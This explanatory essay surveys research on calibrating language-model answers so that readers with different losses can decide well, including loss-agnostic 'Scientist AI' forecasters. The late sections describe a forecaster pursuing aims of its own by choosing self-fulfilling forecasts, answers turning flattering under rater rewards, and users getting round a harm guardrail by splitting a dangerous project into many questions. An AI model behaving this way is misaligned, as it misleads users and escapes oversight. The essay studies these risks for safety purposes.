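The best AI systems now forecast future events about as well as professionals. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, December 2026) reports a comparison that the forecasting site Metaculus ran on questions from May to August 2026. A team of ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best AI bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in spring 2026, but a year earlier it had been 20 points. An average score over all questions doesn't show whether the forecasts are unbiased in the cases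 where a particular user would act, or what a reader would learn from the same forecasts written in prose.

### Calibration for a particular reader

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines calibration for text by the forecasts a reader makes with it. The reader uses the text to give a probability to each possible answer to a related question they face later. For example, a doctor who has to decide which condition a patient has might use a model's clinical note to give each possible condition a probability. The model is linguistically calibrated for that reader if these forecasts are calibrated, either fully or in a weaker sense such as classwise or confidence calibration.

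The forecast now comes from the text and the reader together, so the guarantees of decision calibration carry over to the matching class of users, as long as the text doesn't change the answer. But the same text can be calibrated for one reader and badly misleading for another. It can also be calibrated but useless, like a base-rate forecast, if the reader ignores the text and gives every answer a probability equal to the model's overall accuracy.

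### Training with a simulated reader

Band and colleagues trained a model with a proper loss so that its text would also be informative. They started with Llama 2 7B, a small open model, and first trained it to express doubt. Llama wrote eight paragraphs in response to the same request, and a larger model merged them into one, which expressed more confidence in claims that appeared more often. The researchers then trained Llama to write such merged paragraphs directly.

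The second stage used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn a higher reward. Each round had four steps:

1. The researchers took a trivia question with a known answer and turned it into a request for a paragraph on the subject.
2. The model wrote the paragraph.
3. A simulated reader, built from two small language models, listed the possible answers in the paragraph and gave each a probability.
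4. The model received a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability on the correct answer.

The simulated reader scores each answer separately, so its probabilities may not add up to 1. Without a penalty, a paragraph that led it to give every answer 100% would get the highest possible reward. Band and colleagues therefore subtract λ|1 − S|, where S is the sum of the probabilities. Multiplying correct probabilities by S adds log S to the reward, and log S is never more than S − 1, so the penalty for inflating them exceeds the gain if λ is greater than 1. They used λ = 5.

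One request was about the classic book in which a boy hides in an apple barrel on a ship. The trained model's paragraph gave *Treasure Island*, the correct answer, a 75% chance, *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* 15%, *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer* 5%, and all other books combined 5%.

The table compares this model with one that the researchers trained only to get its facts right. The figures are expected calibration errors for the reader's most likely answer.

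| Questions | Reader | Trained for facts | Trained for calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | People | 0.404 | 0.116 |
| Trivia | Simulated | 0.367 | 0.108 |
| Science exams | Simulated | 0.439 | 0.213 |
| Biomedicine | Simulated | 0.620 | 0.342 |

The calibrated model was at least as accurate as the factual model on all of these questions. Its large improvement in calibration is partly due to a weak comparison. Readers treated text without hedges as certain, so the factual model's calibration error was its share of wrong answers. It was right 59.6% of the time with human readers, which gives an error of 0.404. The first training stage alone produced a model with an error of 0.163.

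The human readers were told to take the text literally and ignore what they already knew, which few people do in practice. The measure also uses only the most likely answer, so it covers users who either name an answer or abstain for a fixed penalty. Someone who wanted to know whether the book's author was American would add the 15% for L. Frank Baum's book to the 5% for Mark Twain's, but none of the tests checked such sums.

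### When "likely" means different things

Many of the trained model's statements of confidence were percentages, which leave less room for interpretation than words do. For a separate test on biographies, Band and colleagues used a table from a 1990 study that translates "possible" as 30%, "likely" as 75% and "almost certain" as 95%. But an individual reader's interpretation can be far from these values.

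Suppose 70% of the claims a model calls "likely" are true. One reader takes the word to mean 60% and another 80%. The average of their readings is correct, but neither reader is calibrated. If the first acts only on probabilities above 65%, they fail to act when they should, and if the second acts only on probabilities above 75%, they act when they shouldn't. Both would make the right decision if the model wrote "70%" instead.

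Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, keep the words but measure how readers take them. They describe the confidence that a text conveys by a distribution over readers, with a mean μ and a concentration κ that is higher when readers agree. Their method rewrites an existing answer:

1. Estimate the confidence behind the answer. One way is to sample 20 answers and see how many share the most common meaning.
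2. Correct the mean, using a curve fitted to past answers and whether they were right. Leave the concentration unchanged.
3. Look up hedging phrases that convey nearly the same distribution to readers.
4. Have a language model rewrite the answer with the help of those phrases.

Yeh and colleagues tested the method with five open models on three sets of questions. When they estimated confidence from repeated samples, calibration error fell by 45% to 59%, depending on the question set. When they fitted the curve on one set and applied it to another, the error fell by 30% to 62%. The method also did better than telling a model to hedge.

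However, the readers in these tests were three language models. The researchers checked this panel against human ratings, but nobody used the rewritten answers to make decisions. The method also corrects only the average of the readers' interpretations. In the example with "likely", that average is already 70%, so the method would leave both readers wrong.

Yeh and colleagues also report a new measure, Faithfulness Divergence, which fell by up to 66%. It is larger when readers' beliefs must move further once the truth is known, and when the readers agreed more closely. When they agree closely, the measure is roughly (1 − μ)/(2μ) if the answer is right and μ/(2(1 − μ)) if it is wrong, where μ is their average confidence in the answer. For claims that are true 90% of the time, this averages 0.50 if the text conveys 90% confidence and 0.30 if it conveys 75%. The measure is therefore not proper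 and can give better scores to underconfident text, so the reductions in calibration error are better evidence.

### What people infer from ordinary answers

Without such rewriting, people tend to trust answers too much. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, each with an explanation. The participants estimated how likely each answer was to be right, without seeing the model's own probability. In the paper's illustration of the problem, a model assigns its answer a 46% chance of being right, and a reader who has seen the explanation puts the chance at 95%.

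Readers overestimated the accuracy of the models' ordinary answers. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the extra length didn't improve accuracy. In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how confident they sounded. When the wording matched the model's own confidence, readers estimated accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. These models are out of date, but the effect of length may persist because it depends on the readers.

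Better wording can only convey as much about a model's errors as its confidence reveals. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) collects results on factual questions, where the model's confidence is typically higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one 70% to 85% of the time. According to the paper, reducing the error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers can mean withholding more than half of the correct ones. Even a well-calibrated model can have this problem.

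### The same information, different decisions

People may also make worse decisions because of how a text presents its facts. Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, give the example of a physician who might choose differently after reading that 70% of patients improve than after reading that 30% have adverse effects. Their framework compares three average payoffs:

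- R₀ is what the user gets without the AI.
- R* is what an ideal reader would get, who draws the correct probabilities from the answer and best responds to them.
- R is what people actually get after reading the answer.

The answer is worth R* − R₀ to an ideal reader, but people gain only R − R₀. Cheng and colleagues call it rhetorical misalignment when R is lower than R*. The comparison resembles calibration decision loss, but it uses people's actual behavior instead of a best response to a number. Rhetorical misalignment doesn't require any intention, though a model could deliberately exploit weaknesses in how people respond to its answers, just as a forecaster can choose to be vague.

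In one experiment, 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience answered questions from the US medical licensing exam. They then read an analysis from one of eight language models and could change their answers. Across 939 responses, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%. On average across the models, participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 2.81% of cases. The rate was zero for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 6.6% for a small Llama variant. With GPT-5.1, 25.6% of responses changed from wrong to right and 2.4% from right to wrong.

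Cheng and colleagues emphasize the harmful switches, but their framework points to a larger loss, because readers ignored good advice much more often than an analysis misled them. The models' answers were right in 65% of cases, and an ideal reader could always copy them, so R* is at least 65%. The analyses raised participants' accuracy by 11.8 percentage points, out of a possible gain of at least 19.3. Participants who began with a wrong answer and read a correct analysis switched to the right answer only 36.4% of the time.

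This loss may have little to do with wording, because people can also ignore advice they understand. No group of participants read the same content in neutral language, so the experiment can't separate the effect of wording from people's tendency to ignore advice. The participants' explanations offer some evidence. In 58.9% of the explanations the researchers classified, the participant had deferred to the AI as an authority.

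To isolate the effect of wording, Cheng and colleagues gave each model the same list of neutral facts to write up. DeepSeek-V3.1 then simulated two readers, one instructed to follow Bayes' rule and the other to show common human biases. The table gives each reader's accuracy for four of the models.

| Model that wrote the text | Bayesian reader | Biased reader |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 92.3% | 91.9% |
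| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.6% | 94.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.1% | 84.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.1% | 74.0% |

The biased reader did noticeably worse only with text from small models. When the models also chose their own facts, the gap for GPT-5.1 grew to 3 points. But the first column gives reason to doubt that the texts contained the same information. An ideal reader should do equally well with any text that contains the same facts, yet the Bayesian reader's accuracy ranged from 80.1% to 93.6%. The small models may have omitted or garbled some facts, or the simulated reader may have been far from ideal.

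### Open-ended answers

The guarantees in earlier sections also assume that someone has listed the possible outcomes. A written answer can be any string of words, and many strings mean the same thing. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, therefore lists the states that matter and groups phrases under them. Suppose a model gives "urgent review" a 45% chance and "immediate escalation" 15%. Rewording the prompt might change these to 20% and 40%, but the two phrases call for the same response, and their total is still 60%.

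That total is the probability that the model will write certain phrases, so Dixon uses separate data to convert it into a calibrated probability of the outcome. In the example, a 60% probability of urgent phrases becomes a 51% chance that the case is urgent. In tests on financial text and simulated data, probabilities from phrases were more accurate than the percentages the same models wrote when asked. The phrase-based probabilities changed little when Dixon paraphrased the prompt, but changing the order of the evidence still affected them.

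This approach works for a hospital that sorts patients into a few categories. It is harder to apply to a general assistant because its developers can't know in advance which states will matter to each user. A list of states long enough to cover every user would bring back the difficulty of calibrating many outcomes.

### Askers who choose their questions

A guarantee that averages over a fixed population may not hold for the questions people ask. Suppose a model gives 70% confidence to its answers on two equally common kinds of question, and is right 90% of the time on the easy kind and 50% on the hard kind. Its answers are calibrated overall. But if doctors already know the answers to the easy questions, they will ask only the hard ones, and the model will be right half the time when it gives 70% confidence. The choice of questions also mattered in Band and colleagues' results, where a model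 trained on trivia had a calibration error with the simulated reader about three times as high on biomedical questions as on trivia.

Users may also mention what they stand to lose. This shouldn't affect the forecast, because the stakes don't change the evidence. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tested this with small models in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*. In one case, a university must decide whether to offer a struggling student academic support. Unnecessary support carries a loss of 100 and failing to prevent a dropout a loss of 1,000, so offering support is the better choice when the probability of dropping out is above 100/1,100, or about 9%. The researchers first asked the models for this probability without mentioning losses, then asked again with different losses and descriptions of the decision.

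The models changed their probabilities when losses were specified, and they sometimes chose actions that contradicted the probabilities in the same reply. Yamin and colleagues then trained them to keep their original probabilities and choose the best action given those probabilities. This made the models much more consistent, even on subjects and descriptions that were not in the training data. But the training didn't use the true outcomes, so a model could learn to be consistent without being calibrated. Yamin and colleagues also cite earlier evaluations in which the most capable models were already fairly but not perfectly consistent.

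### No record of outcomes

Sequential forecasting algorithms don't assume a fixed population, so they could in principle handle questions that users choose. But they need the outcome after each forecast, and a chatbot often gets no feedback on whether its answer was right. Band and colleagues used trivia questions partly because the outcomes of real decisions are so hard to trace.

Asking users to report whether answers were right could make the forecasts worse if users report wrong answers more often than right ones. Suppose a model gives 80% confidence to 100 answers and 80 are right. If users report half of the wrong answers and a tenth of the right ones, the record contains 10 wrong answers and 8 right ones. The model would appear to be right only 44% of the time, and lowering its confidence to match would make its forecasts much worse.

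### No direct test so far

No published study appears to have directly tested decision calibration or omniprediction on language models' written answers when users with different losses rely on the same answers. The closest study is *Task-Aware Calibration* by Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026), who convert free text into task-specific labels, such as a rating from 1 to 5 or a choice between answering and abstaining. They sample many responses to estimate each label's probability, correct these probabilities with labeled data, and output the label with the lowest expected loss.

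This improved the models' outputs across the tasks tested. A measure from Hu and Wu predicted well how much each task would benefit. It is the average amount by which correcting the probabilities would reduce the loss, using the task's own loss function. Expected calibration error was mostly unrelated to the gains. This supports the idea behind decision calibration that the harm from a miscalibrated forecast depends on the user's losses.

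But each of these tasks had its own loss function, and the system made the final choice itself, so no reader had to interpret anything. A direct test of decision calibration would give the same written answers to people with different loss functions, then compare the average loss each person expected with the average loss they incurred. A test of omniprediction would also compare each person's average loss with that of the best rule for them in a benchmark class.

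## Loss-agnostic forecasting as a design for question-answering AI

Decision calibration and omniprediction both separate the forecast from the choice of action. An AI that answers many people's questions could do the same by forecasting outcomes and letting each asker use the forecast and their own losses to decide what to do. Such an AI would be loss-agnostic, meaning nobody's losses would affect its forecasts.

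### Where the proposal comes from

Some researchers arrived at this design while looking for a safe form of very capable AI. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analyzed "oracle AI", which acts on the world only by answering questions. They found that even a system this limited would be hard to control.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposed a version of this design called Scientist AI. One part generates theories that explain the data, and another uses them to estimate the probability that a given answer to a question is true. For each question and answer, the theories imply a single correct probability, so a perfectly trained system could not choose an answer for its effects. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*,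 develop the forecasting part further. They want to train a forecaster that is very unlikely to develop goals, whereas earlier work on oracles tried to contain a superintelligence that might already have them.

Gopalan and colleagues, who introduced omniprediction, had a more practical reason to ignore losses during training. They point out that a forecast of heart disease might inform a choice about daily aspirin or cardiac catheterization, which carry very different risks. Nobody can foresee the risks of future treatments, and a model trained for one loss might need retraining for each new treatment.

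Together, these lines of work suggest the following argument:

- The AI doesn't need to know the asker's values or share them.
- One answer can serve askers who disagree.
- The adjustment for each asker is a simple formula that anyone can inspect.
- The decision, and the responsibility for it, therefore stay with the asker.

In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues argue that nobody knows how to specify an AI agent's goals precisely enough to rule out harmful interpretations. The first premise is appealing because a forecaster would not need such a specification.

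### Three doctors and one forecast

In an invented example, three doctors each ask an AI whether a patient with a swollen leg has a blood clot. The patients' records are identical, and the AI forecasts a 12% chance for each. The first doctor works in a city hospital and can order an ultrasound scan. The second has a rural practice with no scanner but can prescribe blood thinners. The third works on an island and would have to evacuate the patient by helicopter.

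As in the first section, H is the harm from acting if there is no clot, B is the benefit of acting if there is one, and the threshold is H/(B + H). The last column shows the expected gain from acting, which equals (B + H) × (forecast − threshold).

| Doctor | Action | H | B | Threshold | Gain from acting at 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | Scan | 1 | 49 | 2% | 5.0 |
| Rural | Prescribe | 5 | 45 | 10% | 1.0 |
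| Island | Evacuate | 10 | 30 | 25% | −5.2 |

The AI could answer in three ways.

**A forecast alone.** The AI replies "12%" to everyone. If the doctors know their thresholds, the first two act and the third waits, which is best for each. But a city doctor who thinks only a likely clot deserves a scan would skip the scan and give up an expected gain of 5.0.

To tailor a recommendation to each doctor, the AI has to know or guess their options and losses. If it assumes a 10% threshold for everyone, it will wrongly tell the island doctor to evacuate. If it guesses correctly, all three doctors get the right advice with no effort. Even then, the rural doctor can't tell from "prescribe" that the decision was close. Suppose this doctor knows that the patient once had a bleeding ulcer, which raises H from 5 to 7 and the threshold to 13.5%. The doctor should no longer prescribe, but needs to see the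 12% forecast to work this out.

In one design, the AI gives the forecast with a table that lists the threshold for each action and the values of H and B used to calculate it. The doctors can replace any value they disagree with. Somebody still has to choose the original values, and many readers will accept them without checking.

The AI can avoid making value judgments by stating the forecast as a break-even ratio. At 12%, acting is worthwhile if B is more than 0.88/0.12, or about 7.3, times H. The AI can therefore say that the doctor should act if missing a real clot would be more than about seven times as bad as acting on a false alarm. The three doctors' own ratios are 49, 9 and 3, so from this one statement the first two can tell that they should act and the third that they should not.

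The forecast with thresholds seems the best default for most askers, because it spares them the arithmetic and shows how close the decision is. A plain recommendation may be better in an emergency, when there is little time to read a table.

### Someone still has to choose the outcomes

The AI in the example has no losses of its own, but somebody decided it should forecast clots. Patients may also care about bleeding, or being away from their families after an evacuation. If an answer gives a probability for clots but not for bleeding, readers will probably give clots more weight.

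The best reply is that people can agree to add an outcome without agreeing on how bad it is. Developers can publish the list of outcomes, and askers can request additions. But forecasting many outcomes jointly raises the problems described in earlier sections.

Scientist AI has no fixed list of outcomes, because its designers want it to give a probability for any statement that is either true or false. The asker chooses the outcome by choosing the question. This helps only askers who know what to ask. For example, someone who has never heard that blood thinners cause bleeding won't ask about that risk.

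The AI also can't forecast whether an evacuation is "worth it" the way it forecasts a clot. In the 2026 design, developers would record a statement like "Red is the best color" as the fact that a particular person said it. The AI could therefore estimate how many doctors would call the evacuation worthwhile, but its accuracy guarantees wouldn't cover whether those doctors were right. Bengio and colleagues argue that this lets the designers avoid taking sides on whether moral claims can be true.

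### What one answer can promise to everyone

One answer can serve users with different losses only if its guarantee covers those losses. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the forecaster advertise the class of losses it covers, so that users can check whether theirs is included. This is easy if the class includes every loss for a choice between two actions that depends on one yes-or-no outcome. It is much harder for a general assistant, because its developers can't list everything people will ask about.

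A forecast can guide decisions about future treatments only if the outcome it predicts determines whether they work. Suppose a new drug dissolves clots above the knee but not below it. Even a perfectly calibrated probability of a clot is then not enough to decide whether to prescribe the drug, because the doctor needs a separate probability for each location.

The benchmark class has a similar limit. If the developers did not include the rural doctor's rule of thumb, the AI may do worse than that rule.

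### Askers who don't know their own losses

Few doctors could say whether B is 45 or 60, but they seldom need to. At a forecast of 12%, any ratio above 7.3 means ordering the scan. The city doctor's ratio is 49, so that estimate could be wrong by a factor of six without changing the decision.

Small mistakes about the threshold also do little harm. An asker who misjudges their threshold makes the wrong choice only when the forecast falls between the true threshold and the mistaken one. The loss is then (B + H) times the distance from the forecast to the true threshold. If the rural doctor thinks the threshold is 13% instead of 10%, the loss in any one case is at most 50 × 0.03 = 1.5. A large mistake, such as ignoring every clot with a probability below 50%, can cause a much larger loss.

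An AI can help here without choosing the losses. It can ask what a false alarm and a missed clot would mean for this patient, do the calculation and show the numbers it used. With six treatments and several outcomes, however, a single ratio is not enough to choose a treatment. The formula is still simple, but the loss table may have dozens of entries, and few people would check them all. People also misread written answers and ignore good advice, as the previous section showed.

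This weakens the claim that responsibility stays with the asker. It is reasonable to hold the rural doctor responsible for a decision if the doctor saw the forecast, understood that the choice was close and could have chosen differently. It is less reasonable if the doctor always follows the default threshold for lack of time. In that case, much of the responsibility belongs to whoever set the default.

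Sometimes software makes the decision instead of a person. *AI Safety* (2026) describes an AI agent that proposes to install a software patch. A forecaster predicts the consequences, and other software compares the predictions with preset safety thresholds before allowing the installation. The forecaster is still loss-agnostic, but the people who set the thresholds, perhaps months earlier, are responsible for the decision.

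### Harmful askers

A forecast that is useful whatever loss function the user has is also useful to someone who wants to cause harm. Bengio and colleagues (2025) warn that people could use Scientist AI to design biological weapons or tailor propaganda to influence elections. A user could also turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach some goal and having other software carry out the answers.

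The proposed guardrail estimates the harm an answer could cause and withholds the answer if the risk is too high. The 2026 version compares the odds of harm if the system answers with the odds if it doesn't. Suppose answering would raise the chance of harm from 0.1% to 1%. The odds rise from 1/999 to 1/99, a factor of about 10, whose natural logarithm is 2.3. If that exceeds the threshold, the system gives no forecast.

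The guardrail reintroduces values, because someone has to decide which harms count and how much risk is acceptable. But those decisions are in a part of the system that outsiders can examine, and they leave the forecasts unchanged. Giving dangerous askers a false forecast instead would also mislead honest people who ask the same question. Withholding an answer denies it to those people too, but at least they know they didn't get one.

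This is a good reason to keep the guardrail separate from the forecaster, but it doesn't show that the guardrail will work. Someone could split a dangerous project into many harmless-looking questions. The safety proof in the 2026 paper excludes deliberate misuse, and the 2025 paper says that laws and international treaties are needed as well.

### An accurate forecaster with aims of its own

An accurate forecaster can still have aims. For example, an AI that maximized the long-term accuracy of its forecasts would have a reason to make the world more predictable. If publishing any one of several forecasts would make it come true, the AI could also choose which to publish.

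Calibration doesn't guarantee honesty either. Suppose 80% of doctors would describe a swollen leg like the one in the example as a muscle strain. A language model trained to predict what doctors write could give that diagnosis a probability of 80% and be perfectly calibrated about the text, no matter how many of the patients had clots.

Scientist AI therefore separates the statement "a doctor wrote that this is a strain" from the statement "this is a strain". The training data contain the first statement, and the system must estimate the probability of the second as one possible explanation of the first.

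The design requires "consequence-invariant" training to keep the system from acquiring aims. The developers train the forecaster on a fixed set of data and never reward it, or choose between versions of it, based on the effects of its published forecasts. The forecaster can still predict those effects. If several forecasts would each come true if published, separate software chooses among them by criteria that people can audit.

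By contrast, developers of current chatbots commonly reward answers that human raters prefer, and so directly reward an effect on people. A forecaster trained this way could learn to give vague or flattering answers if raters liked them. Consequence-invariant training removes that incentive. It doesn't stop a company with its own interests from choosing slanted data, so the 2026 argument also assumes the developers chose the data neutrally.

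The paper then gives an upper bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous forecaster:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

If all possible forecasters are grouped by how well they fit the training objective, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training has favored any of them. C is the largest factor by which training could increase such a share. If R were one in a million and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a thousand.

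R is arguably small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. To help a dangerous plan succeed, the forecaster would have to underestimate the harm of one step after another while still fitting the data well, and few forecasters would do this by chance. C is arguably small because training never directly rewards this pattern.

The weak point is C, because training could accidentally favor dangerous forecasters, for example if an internal process that pursues goals also improved accuracy. Bengio and colleagues argue that this is unlikely, but their theorem assumes a limit on C and does not prove one. They also specify what their method of separating claims from facts must achieve, but don't give a complete algorithm. The argument therefore gives a reason to expect such a forecaster to be safer than an agent trained by rewards, but it can't yet be used to certify any particular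 system.

Consequence-invariance also limits how a forecaster can be corrected. The sequential algorithms in earlier sections correct a forecaster using the outcomes that follow its own published forecasts. The design forbids this kind of feedback if the forecasts affect those outcomes. Under the 2026 rules, developers may add the outcomes to the data for a later training run, but they can't use them to choose between versions of the current forecaster. The restriction has little benefit for blood clots, because the forecast can't change whether a clot is already there. It matters much more for bank runs or elections, which a forecast can influence.

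### Training for a decision known in advance

Decision-focused learning takes the opposite approach to loss-agnostic forecasting. Developers choose one decision and train the model to minimize the loss from that decision instead of the forecast error. This can work better when the model is too simple to forecast everything well.

Suppose four equally common kinds of patient have clot probabilities of 1%, 5%, 15% and 40%, but a simple model can sort them into only two groups and forecasts the average probability in each. The last three columns show how much more each doctor loses per patient, on average, than if they knew all four probabilities.

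| What the developers minimize | Groups | Forecasts | City | Rural | Island |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The city doctor's loss | 1% / 5%, 15%, 40% | 1% and 20% | 0 | 0.63 | 1.50 |
| Squared error | 1%, 5%, 15% / 40% | 7% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.63 | 0 |

The second model is more accurate, but the city doctor is better off with the first because the second groups the 1% patients with patients who should have a scan, and the doctor needs to tell them apart. A reader commenting on a 2024 blog post by Jessica Hullman cites a general version of this result by Elmachtoub and Grigas, who showed in 2022 that more accurate models can lead to worse decisions and proposed training on the loss from the decision itself.

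The table also shows how this approach harms everyone else. The island doctor never sees a forecast above 25%, so patients with a 40% chance of a clot stay on the island.

A model that could separate all four kinds of patient would give every doctor the best result, so its developers would have no reason to favor one doctor. Decision-focused learning therefore makes sense for a company that trains a small model to plan its own deliveries. It is a poor fit for an assistant with millions of users, because the developers don't know in advance what decisions those users will make.

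In the same 2024 post, Hullman noted that research on omniprediction and multicalibration was mostly theoretical, with far fewer experiments than there were on other ways of expressing uncertainty. Some medical researchers she cites consider it utopian to demand calibration for every combination of patient characteristics. Omniprediction requires less than that, but the best methods have rarely been tested in real clinics.

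### Assistants that infer what the asker wants

Companies that build general assistants are moving toward systems that learn more about each user's values. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version of the company's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI wants its models to understand people's intentions and values well enough to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the guidance covers how a model should use past conversations and memories to work out what someone wants.

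This approach helps askers who can't state their losses. Unlike a forecaster that only answers the question it receives, an assistant can remember that the rural practice has no scanner and go straight to the question of blood thinners. It can also bring up the risk of bleeding with a doctor who didn't think to ask.

An assistant's guess about what the asker fears may distort its forecast. It might describe the same 12% chance of a clot as "a serious possibility" to a doctor who seems anxious about missing clots, and as "unlikely" to one who seems reluctant to treat. Each doctor's losses then affect the decision twice, first through the assistant's wording and again when the doctor decides whether to treat.

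OpenAI's guidance addresses part of this problem by telling the model to approach questions objectively by default and not to adopt a perspective merely because the user seems to want it. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a warning that a model undermines a person's agency when it "privately decides" what they really want. The model may point out what the person might regret, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of their eventual choice as a choice they have already made. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully follow the guidance.

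The two designs are compatible if the assistant's guesses about the asker affect only how it uses the forecast. The guesses could help it decide which outcomes to mention, which treatments to compare and which thresholds to show, while the probability stays the same for everyone with the same evidence. Developers could test this by putting the same medical record into conversations with different askers and checking that the forecast stays at 12% even if the recommendation changes.

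Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's guidance have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A harder example would be the rural doctor saying, "Just tell me what to do." A good answer would give a recommendation, because the doctor asked for one, and include the forecast and the treatment threshold to show how close the decision is. The model could say to prescribe the blood thinner unless the patient has an unusually high risk of bleeding, because the chance of a clot is 12% and treatment is usually worthwhile above 10%.
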